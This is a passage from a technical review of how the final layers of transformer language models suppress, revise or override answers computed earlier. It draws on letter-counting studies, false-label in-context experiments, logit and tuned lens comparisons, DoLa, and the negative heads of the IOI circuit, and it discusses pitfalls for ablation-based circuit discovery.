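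Researchers could test whether the last layers have a distinct function by ablating groups of suppression neurons at different depths and comparing the damage to calibration with the damage to the choice of token. The groups would need to have the same total effect on the output. Otherwise the last neurons would look special simply because fewer layers remain after them for self-repair. If a separate last stage handles calibration, calibration's share of the damage should rise suddenly near the end.

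Testing the claim about obsolete features requires a different experiment. A researcher could identify a feature that a middle layer uses, such as the sense of "bank", measure how much of it the final layers remove, and add the removed part back just before the final normalization. If the feature had become noise, this should raise the loss more than adding a random vector of the same length. Repeating the test with the normalization scale frozen would show whether the feature interferes with particular tokens or only changes the model's confidence.

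Ouro runs the same suppression neurons in all four passes, so their activity could also be compared across passes. If they are about equally active in each pass, their place in the block determines what they do. If they become active only once a token has settled, whichever pass that is, the final stage is better described as a response to a nearly finished prediction than as a region of the network.

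## When the final layers replace a correct answer with a wrong one

Some researchers argue that a language model can work out a correct answer in its earlier layers and then suppress it in the final ones. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues claim this most directly in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, their study of how models count letters. If they are right, late suppression causes errors as well as restraining overconfidence.

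### Counting the letters in a word

Datta and colleagues had models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They tested both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3.

The base models did about as well as guessing, which would be right 33 percent of the time. Qwen and Gemma answered 1 to almost everything, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Instruction tuning raised accuracy only to around 40 percent, and most of the tuned models alternated between 1 and 2.

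To check whether the models represented the count internally, the researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream, with separate probes for each letter and layer, and tested them on new words. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate in most layers of every model. They could recover the right count even when the model answered incorrectly.

That figure needs a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. The probes for each letter covered only the counts for which the researchers could find 1,000 words. Few words contain "q" twice, so a probe for "q" may only have had to tell words with no "q" from words with one, in which case guessing would be right half the time.

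The researchers then used the logit lens to find where the answer goes wrong. At each layer they calculated

gap = probability of the model's final answer − probability of the right answer

and averaged it over about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. The gap widened most at the end of the network. The table shows how much each late component widened it, in percentage points.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
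|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The larger and instruction-tuned models had similar profiles. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components form "negative circuits" that override a correct count, and that neither scale nor post-training removes them.

### Whether the last layers work against the right answer

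The choice of prompts guaranteed part of this result. A wrong answer leads at the end of every prompt in the sample, so the gap had to open somewhere. It was unlikely to open early, because a number usually doesn't top the lens ranking until late in the network. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found that in five Llama and Qwen models a number first ranked top between 75 and 88 percent of the way through the network.

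Prompts that the model answers correctly can't serve as a comparison either. On those prompts the final answer and the right answer are the same token, so the gap is zero at every layer.

The gap can also widen when nothing has suppressed the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 3 and the model outputs 1.

| Token | Before the last layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
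| "3" | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Everything else | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The gap grows from 5 to 30 points, even though the last layer makes the right answer six times as likely. The layer only moves probability from other tokens to digits, and "1" is twice as likely as "3" both before and after. Measuring the difference between the two logits would have made this clear, because that difference doesn't change. Datta and colleagues used a logit difference in their patching experiments, but not here.

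The paper's numbers suggest that something like this happened. It reports that the last layer raises the probability of Qwen2.5-3B's usual answer by about 30 percent and Llama's by about 7 percent. If these are percentage points from the same prompts, Qwen's last layer raised the wrong answer by 30 points but widened its lead over the right answer by only 17, so the right answer must have gained about 13 points. In Llama, the right answer would have lost less than one point. In both models, the last layer would then be promoting a wrong answer while barely suppressing the right one, if at all.

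A general preference for "1" would explain Qwen's results equally well. A last layer that raises "1" after every question of this kind helps on the one-third of prompts where 1 is correct. It does harm only if the earlier layers would have answered the other prompts better. Checking this would require comparing the accuracy of the lens reading before the last layers with that of the final output, which the paper doesn't do.

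Some of the information may also never reach the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens were more than 90 percent accurate in the first layers, but accuracy at the last token was below 80 percent in every layer. This loss, which Datta and colleagues acknowledge, means that late suppression can't be the whole explanation.

Activation patching gives some causal evidence. The researchers ran the model on two prompts, such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is". They then copied one component's output from the first run into the second and measured how far this moved the second run's answer towards the right answer for "apple". Copying the output of L32H4, an attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, moved it away from that answer by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two runs, so this head responds to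 the right answer by pushing the model away from it.

However, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model leaned towards the right answer on the first prompt. L32H4 therefore opposes answers that the model tends to favour, much as L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small, and the experiment doesn't show that the head turns right answers into wrong ones. The paper places the head in the final layer, but layer 32 is not the last of the model's 36 layers. The 10 to 15 percent figure may also exaggerate the head's typical effect, because the researchers gave larger effects more weight when averaging over token positions. If a head had an effect of −0.1 at one position and none at nine others, this average would be −0.1, although the ordinary mean would be −0.01.

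The most useful test would be to ablate the last MLP on prompts the model gets wrong and see whether the model then counts correctly. Datta and colleagues didn't ablate any of the components they call suppressive.

### Removing the late component

Venkatesh ran a test of this kind on a related task, in which instruction-tuned models count how often "apple" appears in a list of nothing else. When the word appeared ten times, separated by spaces, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models correctly answered 10. In each model that failed, the lens reading switched to the wrong number at an MLP between 85 and 93 percent of the way through the network.

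Removing that MLP from Llama 3.2 1B never produced a correct answer. The model still output 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and it output 16 for 12 or 15 words. For eight words, its output changed from the correct 8 to 7. The lens reading just before the MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the MLP usually replaced one wrong number with another.

Llama 3.2 3B looks more like a case of suppression. With ten words in the list, the lens reads 10 before the MLP in layer 26 and 14 after it. But the lens also reads 10 before that MLP for lists of 11 and 12 words, so the correct reading for ten words is probably a coincidence. Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average over lists of different words. The model had answered 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, and with the replacement it answered 11, 11 and 13. All three are closer to the truth, but only one is right. Setting the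 MLP's output to zero instead gave 14, 10 and 14.

This MLP therefore contributes to the error, but removing it doesn't reveal an already complete correct answer. Venkatesh argues that the count was already present in the model because probes predict it almost perfectly. But the probes were trained on only 13 prompts, which get longer as the count rises, so they could have predicted the count from prompt length.

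The same MLP helps when the list is formatted differently. With spaces between the words, it favours the wrong answer by 1.75 logit points. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it favours the right answer by 2.1 to 4.1 points, and the model counts correctly. Venkatesh used only one prompt per condition, so these numbers may not generalise, but they make it hard to describe the MLP as a suppressor of correct counts.

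### Answers that models lose while reading code

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied a larger set of errors. They gave 16 models short Python programs whose result is a single digit, and read each layer in two ways. First, they used a linear probe. Second, they inserted the layer's residual stream into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. This second method tests whether the model itself can use what the layer contains.

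A program is "overprocessed" if both readings are right at some layer but the final answer is wrong. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 14 percent of programs that only pass values between variables were overprocessed, compared with 36 percent of programs that do arithmetic. The share rose from 25 to 48 percent as the number of arithmetic steps increased from two to four.

Some of these cases are probably due to chance, because there are only ten possible answers, the model has 28 layers, and a single layer with two correct readings is enough to qualify. When the researchers required three correct layers in a row, a quarter of the programs that had counted as reaching the right answer no longer did, but overprocessed programs remained common.

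They tested whether the earlier state was still useful by mixing it back into the residual stream two layers later, at a strength of 30 percent. This corrected 48 percent of the overprocessed answers on average, but it also made many right answers wrong. On the arithmetic programs, it corrected 40 percent of the wrong answers and changed 40 percent of the right ones to wrong, though the second figure comes from only about 25 programs. The method also isn't practical, because finding the layer to copy from requires knowing the right answer.

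A narrower intervention comes closer to the test that the letter-counting study lacked. For 82 overprocessed programs, the researchers found the layer at which the wrong digit moved ahead and stayed ahead. In 65 of them, this was one of the last six layers. They then removed only the part of that layer's attention output that distinguished the wrong digit from the right one. This corrected 13 percent of the answers, and doing the same to the MLP output corrected 16 percent. Removing a random direction from the attention output corrected none.

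So late layers cause some of these errors. But most of the wrong answers remained even when the researchers removed the same direction from the attention output of every layer from that point on. They suggest that several late layers produce the wrong answer together. Attention matters more in the base Qwen 2.5 models, while MLPs matter more in Llama and DeepSeek-Coder.

The layer where an answer changes may not be the one that causes the change. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models trained to describe another model's activations. After fine-tuning, some of them had stopped reporting a particular concept. The concept weakened most in the late layers, but undoing the fine-tuning in the final layers didn't reliably restore it. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23, in the middle to late part of the network, worked best.

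Other failures to express what a model seems to know begin before the last layers. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examined models that carry out a request without pointing out a false statement in it. In late layers, attention to the false statement was about twice as high when the models failed to correct it as when they corrected it. By then, the models had already settled on complying in the middle layers.

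### False examples in the prompt

The idea that late layers can make a correct answer wrong predates these studies. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 worked examples before each question. In some prompts, every example had the wrong label. A prompt might label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", then ask the model to classify a new review.

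With few exceptions, accuracy was similar for true and false labels in the early layers. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, and accuracy with false labels fell towards the end of the model. In all 11 models, stopping early gave better answers than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues called this overthinking, a term from earlier work on image classifiers.

They read the answers with the logit lens, which here is the same as zeroing the output of every later layer. They also zeroed only the attention heads or only the MLPs in those layers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

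| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers removed | False labels, late heads removed | True labels, full model | True labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, the late layers lower accuracy by about 10 points when the labels are false and raise it by only 1.5 when they are true. Removing only the late attention heads has nearly the same effect as removing the whole layers, while removing only the late MLPs makes little difference. In GPT-NeoX, the differences are smaller than the standard error.

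The heads cause errors by copying false labels from the prompt. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the question, and zeroed the five strongest in GPT-J. Averaged over the datasets, this closed 39 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with true labels and prompts with false ones, and it barely reduced accuracy when the labels were true. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. On a toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 points more than the correct label's. They are closely related to induction heads and have the opposite effect to L10H7, which improves predictions by suppressing bad copies. Copying is the more direct threat to a correct answer here, and entropy neurons seem to reduce it only slightly when a prompt contradicts stored knowledge.

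It is debatable whether the model's final answer is a mistake. These models learned to predict text, and if a text has labelled 20 positive reviews "negative", the best prediction of the next label is "negative". Halawi and colleagues call the result harmful because they want the model to tell the truth. Both judgements are reasonable, but the late layers look defective only if the model is supposed to be truthful.

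These layers also include more than the last few. Accuracy diverges between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J and around layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. The truncated models in the table are missing between a quarter and two fifths of their layers.

Removing so many layers lowers performance only slightly when the labels are true, but this doesn't show that models can do without them in general. The truncated model only has to rank a few labels, and the researchers correct for any general preference between them by comparing each label's probability with its median over the dataset. Predicting ordinary text is harder, and on that task Lad and colleagues found that models were more sensitive to changes in their last layers than in their middle ones.

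### What the lenses add to the picture

Most of these studies use the logit lens at some point. Its reading at a given layer is the prediction of a truncated model, with all later layers removed. This suited Halawi and colleagues, who wanted to know how a truncated model performs. But the reading alone doesn't establish that the full model had an answer and lost it.

Suppose the last layer adds 2 to the logit of "1" on every text, because the model happens to store its preference for common tokens there. Before that layer, the lens gives "3" a logit of 3 and "1" a logit of 2. Afterwards, "1" has a logit of 4 and "3" still has 3, so the lens appears to show a right answer turning into a wrong one. But the model could have stored the same constant in an earlier layer without changing its outputs, and the lens would then have shown "1" ahead before the last layer too.

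Real models do have large systematic differences of this sort. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues compared the average probability that the logit lens gives each token with the average in the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between these two averages was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. At 4 bits, the logit lens average gives a typical token from the model's output only about a sixteenth of the probability that the final output average gives it. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, which differ in size by a factor of 75, were only 0.0068 bits apart.

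They also found that the way the residual stream represents information drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last layer. In the letter-counting results, a sudden change in representation at the end could therefore look like a sudden change of answer. The lens is even less accurate for two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, where its top token is often the current input token in more than half the layers.

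The tuned lens's learned correction for layer k, called a translator, deals with both problems:

tuned lens at layer k = U × Norm(Aₖ rₖ + bₖ)

The learned vector b approximates what the remaining layers add on average, and the learned matrix A converts the stream from layer k's format into the last layer's. Both are the same for every text. In the example above, b would include the constant 2, and the apparent reversal would disappear.

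The choice of lens can change where a computation seems to happen. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) compared a raw and a learned lens on a model completing word patterns such as "best" to "worst". The relevant activity appeared only in layers 9 to 11 with the raw lens, but six layers earlier with the learned one, which also raised the accuracy of readings from the middle layers from 5–8 percent to 30–36 percent. When a raw reading changes in a late layer, the model may therefore have computed the new answer earlier, in a form the raw lens could not read.

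Overthinking also appears with the tuned lens, so it isn't merely a result of reading early layers in the wrong format. Belrose and colleagues used this lens to repeat the false-label experiment on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the raw lens works badly. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy again peaked in an early layer, at around 40 to 45 percent, and fell to chance by the final layer.

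They also checked that the tuned lens relies on features the model itself uses. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they identified the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction. Removing those directions also tended to change the model's own output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two effects.

But a translator can imitate the final output without following the model's steps. For example, it might learn that a stream representing France often leads to "Paris", and so show "Paris" several layers before the model has retrieved the capital's name. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. So the tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it, and any later error then looks like the loss of a finished answer.

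When the logit lens doesn't show an answer at some layer, that is also weak evidence that the layer lacks the relevant information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found vectors that make a model perform a task when added to the residual stream, even though the logit lens can't read the task's answers from the layers involved. A simplified tuned lens, which could rescale the entries of the stream but not combine them, made the readings slightly worse in four of six models.

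The useful next step for the letter-counting study would be to take both readings on the same prompts, including ones the model answers correctly. If the late drop disappears with the tuned lens, it probably came from something the last layers do on every text. If it remains, those layers are responding to something in the question.

### When late revision helps

If the last layers usually replaced good answers with bad ones, amplifying their changes should make a model less accurate. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, did roughly this and found that it often helps. At each step, their method compares the model's final probabilities with a lens reading from an earlier layer:

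score = ln(final probability) − ln(earlier probability)

It uses the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final output, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. It also excludes any token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's, because small fluctuations could otherwise cause a very unlikely token to be chosen.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. An early layer gives "Seattle" 50 percent and "Olympia" 5 percent, and the last layer gives them 45 and 30 percent. The model would answer "Seattle". A score based on the ratio of each word's last-layer probability to its early-layer probability favours "Olympia", which has grown sixfold while "Seattle" has fallen slightly. The numbers are invented, but Chuang and colleagues use the same two cities to illustrate that LLaMA-7B's predictions of names and dates often keep changing in its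 last few layers.

They tested four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from between 27 and 35 percent to between 41 and 49 percent. Some of this gain came from answering more often rather than from better recall. The 33-billion-parameter model gained 17 points mainly because it declined to answer 8 percent of the questions instead of 38 percent. The share of its answers that counted as truthful fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent.

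The gains on school mathematics problems were smaller, ranging from 1.3 to 2.8 points in the three larger models, and the smallest model got slightly worse. For these problems, the best layers to contrast with were in the first half of the network, so the method amplified changes from much more of the network than the last few layers. The method also did not improve factual accuracy in a small GPT-2. Chuang and colleagues suggest that contrasting layers works only in models large enough to store different knowledge at different depths.

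More recent evidence from reasoning models points the same way. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that accurate answers contain a larger share of tokens whose predictions settle late. They also used this share to choose among several answers to the same question, which matched or beat ordinary majority voting with about half the computation. This doesn't prove that the late changes caused the accuracy, since more real calculation in an answer might both improve it and make more of its tokens settle late.

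Chen, Guo and colleagues have causal evidence from the same Qwen model in which they found overprocessed answers. They compared programs that use a loop with programs that write out the same steps. The model did better on the loops, and its late MLPs accounted for much of the difference. Copying the MLP outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the written-out version closed 83 percent of the gap in the right answer's logit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying in an MLP output from an unrelated program closed 30 percent of the gap and corrected none.

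## What is missed when a circuit is traced only to the middle layers

Researchers often explain a behaviour by tracing it only to the layer where the model computes the relevant information. Components above that layer can weaken, rescale or override the result, so an explanation may be accurate up to that layer and still be wrong about the output. Researchers can easily leave out components that work against the behaviour, treat a small ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant, miss changes in confidence by freezing the final normalization, or assume that the model uses any information a probe can read in a middle layer to produce its output.

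### A trace that stops at layer 9

The IOI task in GPT-2 Small is a good test case because researchers have traced it all the way to the output. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a software library that many interpretability researchers use, adds up the contributions to the logit difference layer by layer for eight IOI sentences:

running total after layer k = (u(right name) − u(wrong name)) · rₖ / s

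Here rₖ is the residual stream after layer k, and s is the normalization scale from the complete run. At the last layer, the running total equals the model's actual logit difference, which averages 3.55 for these sentences.

The model can't do the task at all before layer 7, and almost all of its preference for the right name comes from attention in layer 9, mainly from the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. The attention heads in layers 10 and 11 then lower that preference. A researcher who stopped at layer 9 would correctly conclude that the name movers copy the right name and that the model strongly prefers it, but might wrongly expect the last two layers to increase the preference or leave it alone.

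L10H7 accounts for much of the decrease. According to TransformerLens, it makes the wrong name seven times as likely relative to the right one, so its direct effect on the logit difference is about −1.95 (−ln 7).

| Contributions counted | Logit difference | How many times as likely the right name is |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except L10H7 | 5.50 | 245 |
| L10H7 alone | −1.95 | 1/7 |
| Whole model | 3.55 | 35 |

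(The first row isn't the running total at layer 9, because it also includes the other components in layers 10 and 11.)

Including attention head L10H7 in the circuit doesn't change which name the model prefers, but it reduces that preference by a factor of seven. It also adds a function to the description of the circuit, which now finds a name, copies it, and limits the model's confidence in it.

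Ablation leads to a similar conclusion with smaller numbers. Wang and colleagues removed the two negative heads separately and together while running the circuit on its own.

| Negative heads in the circuit | Logit difference | How many times as likely the right name is |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 and L11H10 | 2.62 | 14 |
| L10H7 only | 3.13 | 23 |
| L11H10 only | 3.27 | 26 |
| Neither | 4.07 | 59 |

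Removing L10H7 raises the logit difference by 0.65 if L11H10 is present and by 0.94 if L11H10 is absent. This is consistent with L11H10 suppressing the name more when L10H7 is missing. Removing both heads raises the logit difference by 1.45, while the increases from removing each one alone add up to only 1.16, so testing them one at a time underestimates their combined effect.

Late layers may also restrain predictions in other tasks. The documentation for Tuned Lens, a related software library, includes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1221 to 12", where the model has to complete the second year. Most of the support for a valid year comes from layers 8 to 11, but layer 11, especially its MLP, appears to reduce confidence. This observation comes from a few examples, so it is much weaker evidence than the IOI experiments.

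### Small ablation effects

The name movers supply most of the direct support for the correct name, but removing all three from the full model lowers the logit difference by only 5 percent, or about 0.18. A researcher who kept only components with an ablation effect above 0.2 would discard the heads that do most of the copying.

The order of removal can make a helpful head look harmful. In the isolated circuit, removing L9H9 lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, and also removing L10H0 lowered it to 1.91. Removing L9H6 next raised it to 2.11, although L9H6 has one of the largest positive direct effects in the intact model.

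The MLPs are a more serious example. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still did well on IOI when they ablated any single MLP except the first. When they ablated the other eleven together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name. Removing so many layers may damage the model in ways that have little to do with IOI. But the result means we can't conclude that these MLPs are unimportant just because each one has a small effect.

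Ablating a model can also mislead researchers about what its remaining components normally do. After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, L10H7's contribution to the right answer became positive. Someone who examined only the ablated model could reasonably classify L10H7 as another name mover.

McGrath and colleagues found that the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers in their Chinchilla model. They warn that more important components may be more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ranking components by total effect would tend to underrate the ones that matter most.

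Direct effects aren't a safe replacement. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a four-layer transformer in which some heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. Anyone who stopped a trace between an early head and the head that erases its output would credit the early head with an effect that never reaches the logits.

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is important or irrelevant. The answer depends on whether we want to explain the normal run or predict the result of removing the component. The direct effect describes where the logit came from in the normal run, while the total effect describes what would happen if the component were removed.

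### Missing changes in confidence

Suppose an entropy neuron raises the final normalization scale by 10 percent on an IOI sentence where the logit difference would have been 3.55. The difference falls to 3.23, making the correct name 25 times as likely as the wrong one instead of 35 times. If a researcher freezes the scale at its value from this run, the neuron appears to contribute nothing. Every other component's contribution is about 9 percent smaller than it would have been without the neuron, but the list of contributions doesn't show why.

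A trace that stops before the last layer misses these neurons, and measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal them either, since they hardly affect the ranking. The logit difference does change, but a larger scale and weaker support for the right name both shrink it, so the change alone doesn't show which one occurred. Comparing several pairs of tokens helps, because a larger scale alone shrinks all logit differences by the same factor.

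The final normalization in GPT-2 also adds a fixed offset, which is easy to overlook when adding up contributions. According to a TransformerLens notebook, this offset raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the text. The notebook uses each pair of names in both roles, which cancels the preference, but in a trace of a single sentence the offset could account for more than a quarter of a typical logit difference.

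### Reading information that the output may not use

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not how much the output depends on it. In IOI, for example, the S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the identity of the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference was approximately

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

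Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the identity signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. The formula's average error is 7 percent of the normal logit difference. A probe might read both signals equally well, but the output depends more than twice as much on the position signal as on the identity signal.

Later layers may hardly use the information a probe reads. In the letter-counting study, probes recovered the right count far more often than the models gave it. To show that the output depends on what a probe reads, a researcher has to change that information and check that the output changes as predicted.

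A similar problem arises when researchers classify heads by where they attend. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) criticizes detectors that look for heads attending to the same token the model then produces. These detectors miss heads that use the meaning of a passage without copying its words. They could also mistake L10H7 for a head that helps retrieve the answer, because it attends to "Mary" just before the model outputs "Mary" and its effect is clear only from what it writes.

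### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for whether a circuit explains a behaviour. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit running with all other heads ablated, and K a set of components from the circuit. The tests are:

- Faithfulness: the difference between F(M) and F(C) should be small.
- Completeness: the difference between F(M without K) and F(C without K) should be small for every choice of K.
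- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference to F(C without K).

All three tests use the absolute size of the difference, so a logit difference that is too large counts against a circuit as much as one that is too small.

The IOI circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13 percent of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit that had half as many heads and no negative or backup name movers. The simpler circuit's gap was 0.1, so by this test it is the better explanation, even though it leaves out the negative heads.

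The likely reason is that the omissions offset each other. Leaving out heads that support the right answer lowers the logit difference, while leaving out the negative heads raises it. Averaging across sentences can hide errors in the same way. Two sentences in the TransformerLens notebook have logit differences of 1.72 and 5.77. A circuit that produced 3.745 for both would have an average faithfulness gap of zero, despite being off by about 2 on each sentence.

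The completeness test is much better at exposing omissions. It removes the same set of components, K, from the circuit and the full model, then compares their performance. If K contains the name movers, the full model still works because the backup heads take over, but the simpler circuit has no backup heads and does badly. The test can also reveal missing negative heads when K contains the components that had been offsetting their absence. However, a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible choices of K, so researchers can try only a few.

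Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a search algorithm built one component at a time to maximize the gap. The full circuit did well on the random sets and the classes. But the search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, and the simpler circuit had similarly large gaps. The sets the search found mixed heads from several classes, so it is hard to tell what the circuit is missing.

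Minimality instead checks for components that don't belong in the circuit. It can't detect a missing negative head, but it helps justify including one. With L11H10 already removed, removing L10H7 changes the logit difference by 0.94, which is 26 percent of the full model's logit difference. The test also reduces the risk of discarding a component because of self-repair, since K can include the heads that would compensate for it. But the test is lenient enough that two of the backup heads passed with changes of only 0.04.

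None of these tests would have found the entropy neurons. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so every MLP neuron remained in every version of the circuit. The tests also don't show whether the output uses a particular piece of information, because a head can be essential for one signal it carries while a probe detects a different one in the same head.

### How automated tools treat the late layers

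Automated circuit discovery replaces much of a researcher's judgement with a rule. A typical algorithm removes components or connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes a chosen score. McGrath and colleagues began studying self-repair because they were trying to automate ablation this way.

Whether a circuit-finding algorithm keeps negative heads depends on its rule for discarding components. If it discards every component whose removal doesn't lower the logit difference, it will discard both negative heads. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods that look only for helpful components won't produce faithful explanations.

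Using the absolute size of the change avoids this problem but leaves another. Suppose an algorithm discards components that change the IOI logit difference by less than 0.7. If it tests L10H7 first, the change is 0.65, so it discards that head. Removing L11H10 then changes the score by 0.80, so L11H10 stays. If it tests L11H10 first, the change is 0.51, and L10H7 is the one that stays. The algorithm would therefore report one negative head either way, but which one depends only on the order of testing. (If the intact circuit's logit difference is really 3.1, as Wang and colleagues' faithfulness result implies, the first change is below 0.2 in both orders, and the problem is worse.)

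Testing every component separately is slow in a large model. Attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of many replacements, with only two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 IOI sentences with their version of GPT-2 Small that has no LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm made direct effects exact, but it did not make the gradient estimates more accurate. Other nonlinear parts of the model are therefore probably responsible for much of the error that many researchers had blamed on normalization.

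*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) used gradients to narrow a search over attention heads in EuroLLM, a translation-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters. For each head, the researchers forced almost all of its attention onto a particular word in an IOI sentence and measured the change in the logit difference. The 3 percent of head and word combinations that the gradients ranked highest included every case where the difference rose by more than 0.60, which saved almost 97 percent of the computation. To make the paper's plot easier to read, the researchers left out the combinations that lowered the logit difference, so readers learn little about which heads could work against the task.

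Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, describe how a model processes one prompt. They divide the model's activity into learned features and estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output tokens. These contributions can be negative, so a suppressing feature can appear in the graph. But it can disappear if a researcher keeps only the features that support the answer when simplifying the graph.

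Normalization is harder to include. Baroni and colleagues report that research based on learned features usually holds the normalization scale constant. The features' contributions then add up, but a feature that acts mainly through the scale will have almost no direct link to the output. A graph of the normal run also can't show how strongly a backup component that does little in that run would respond to an ablation. Researchers have to intervene in the complete model to measure that response.

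Published reference answers can help correct some of these biases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines how to evaluate AI agents that explain circuits, and its list of IOI heads includes both negative heads. An agent that found only the heads supporting the right name would give an incomplete answer.

### Why circuit discovery often still works

Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit discovery can still work despite self-repair, because it only has to identify which components belong in a circuit, not measure their effects exactly. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is incomplete on average, so an important component can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out.

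Suppose one head has a direct effect of 2 and most others have effects below 0.05. If later components make up for 70 percent of the first head's contribution, its ablation effect is still 0.6, at least twelve times as large as that of most others. McGrath and colleagues similarly conclude that automated ablation still provides some signal, because compensation is usually incomplete.

Good evidence suggests that direct effects are concentrated in a few heads. Only a handful of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads make a large direct contribution in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues also found a small set of influential heads in GPT-2 Medium, though some of them didn't attend to either name, so their function was less clear.

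The defence is weaker when components differ in how much self-repair they receive. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 and 80 percent self-repair has an ablation effect of 0.1, so it would rank below a head with a direct effect of 0.3 and no self-repair. Rushing and Nanda accept that components near the cut-off may end up on the wrong side of it. They also note that self-repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts. This exception matters because circuit researchers mostly use such sets.

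The defence also doesn't apply to work that a model spreads over many components. Each of the later MLPs in GPT-2 Small has a small effect on IOI, but the model can't do the task if all of them are removed. Even a search that finds every important component can give wrong estimates of how strongly each one affects the output. Those estimates may be good enough for drawing a diagram, but not for predicting the model's error rate.

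### Practical checks

A circuit analysis should continue to the logits even if the most interesting computation happens earlier. With the normalization scale frozen, the contributions of all components, plus any fixed offset, should add up to the model's logit difference. The TransformerLens notebook makes this check and gets 3.552 both ways. The gap between a proposed explanation's total and the model's logit difference measures what the explanation leaves out.

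A circuit analysis should report positive and negative contributions separately. A logit difference of 3.55 could come from components that add 3.55 and none that subtract, or from components that add 10 and others that subtract 6.45. The net figure is the same in both cases, but a model of the second kind is likely to be more sensitive to changes in its late layers.

Comparing each component's direct effect with its total effect shows where more work is needed. If the direct effect is much larger, later components or the normalization may be compensating, which the researcher should test by ablating groups of components together. If the total effect is much larger, the component probably acts by supplying information to other components. If both are small, the component may still matter as a backup or as part of a large group.

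Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation. They recommend keeping the model close to its normal state, for example by freezing the normalization during an ablation or by using path patching.

Always freezing the normalization would hide the effect of entropy neurons, however, so it is better to run each important ablation twice, once with the scale frozen and once with it free to change. If the results agree, normalization accounts for little of the effect. If they differ, the researcher should also report entropy and loss, because rankings and accuracy may not change.

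### Safety arguments based on middle layers

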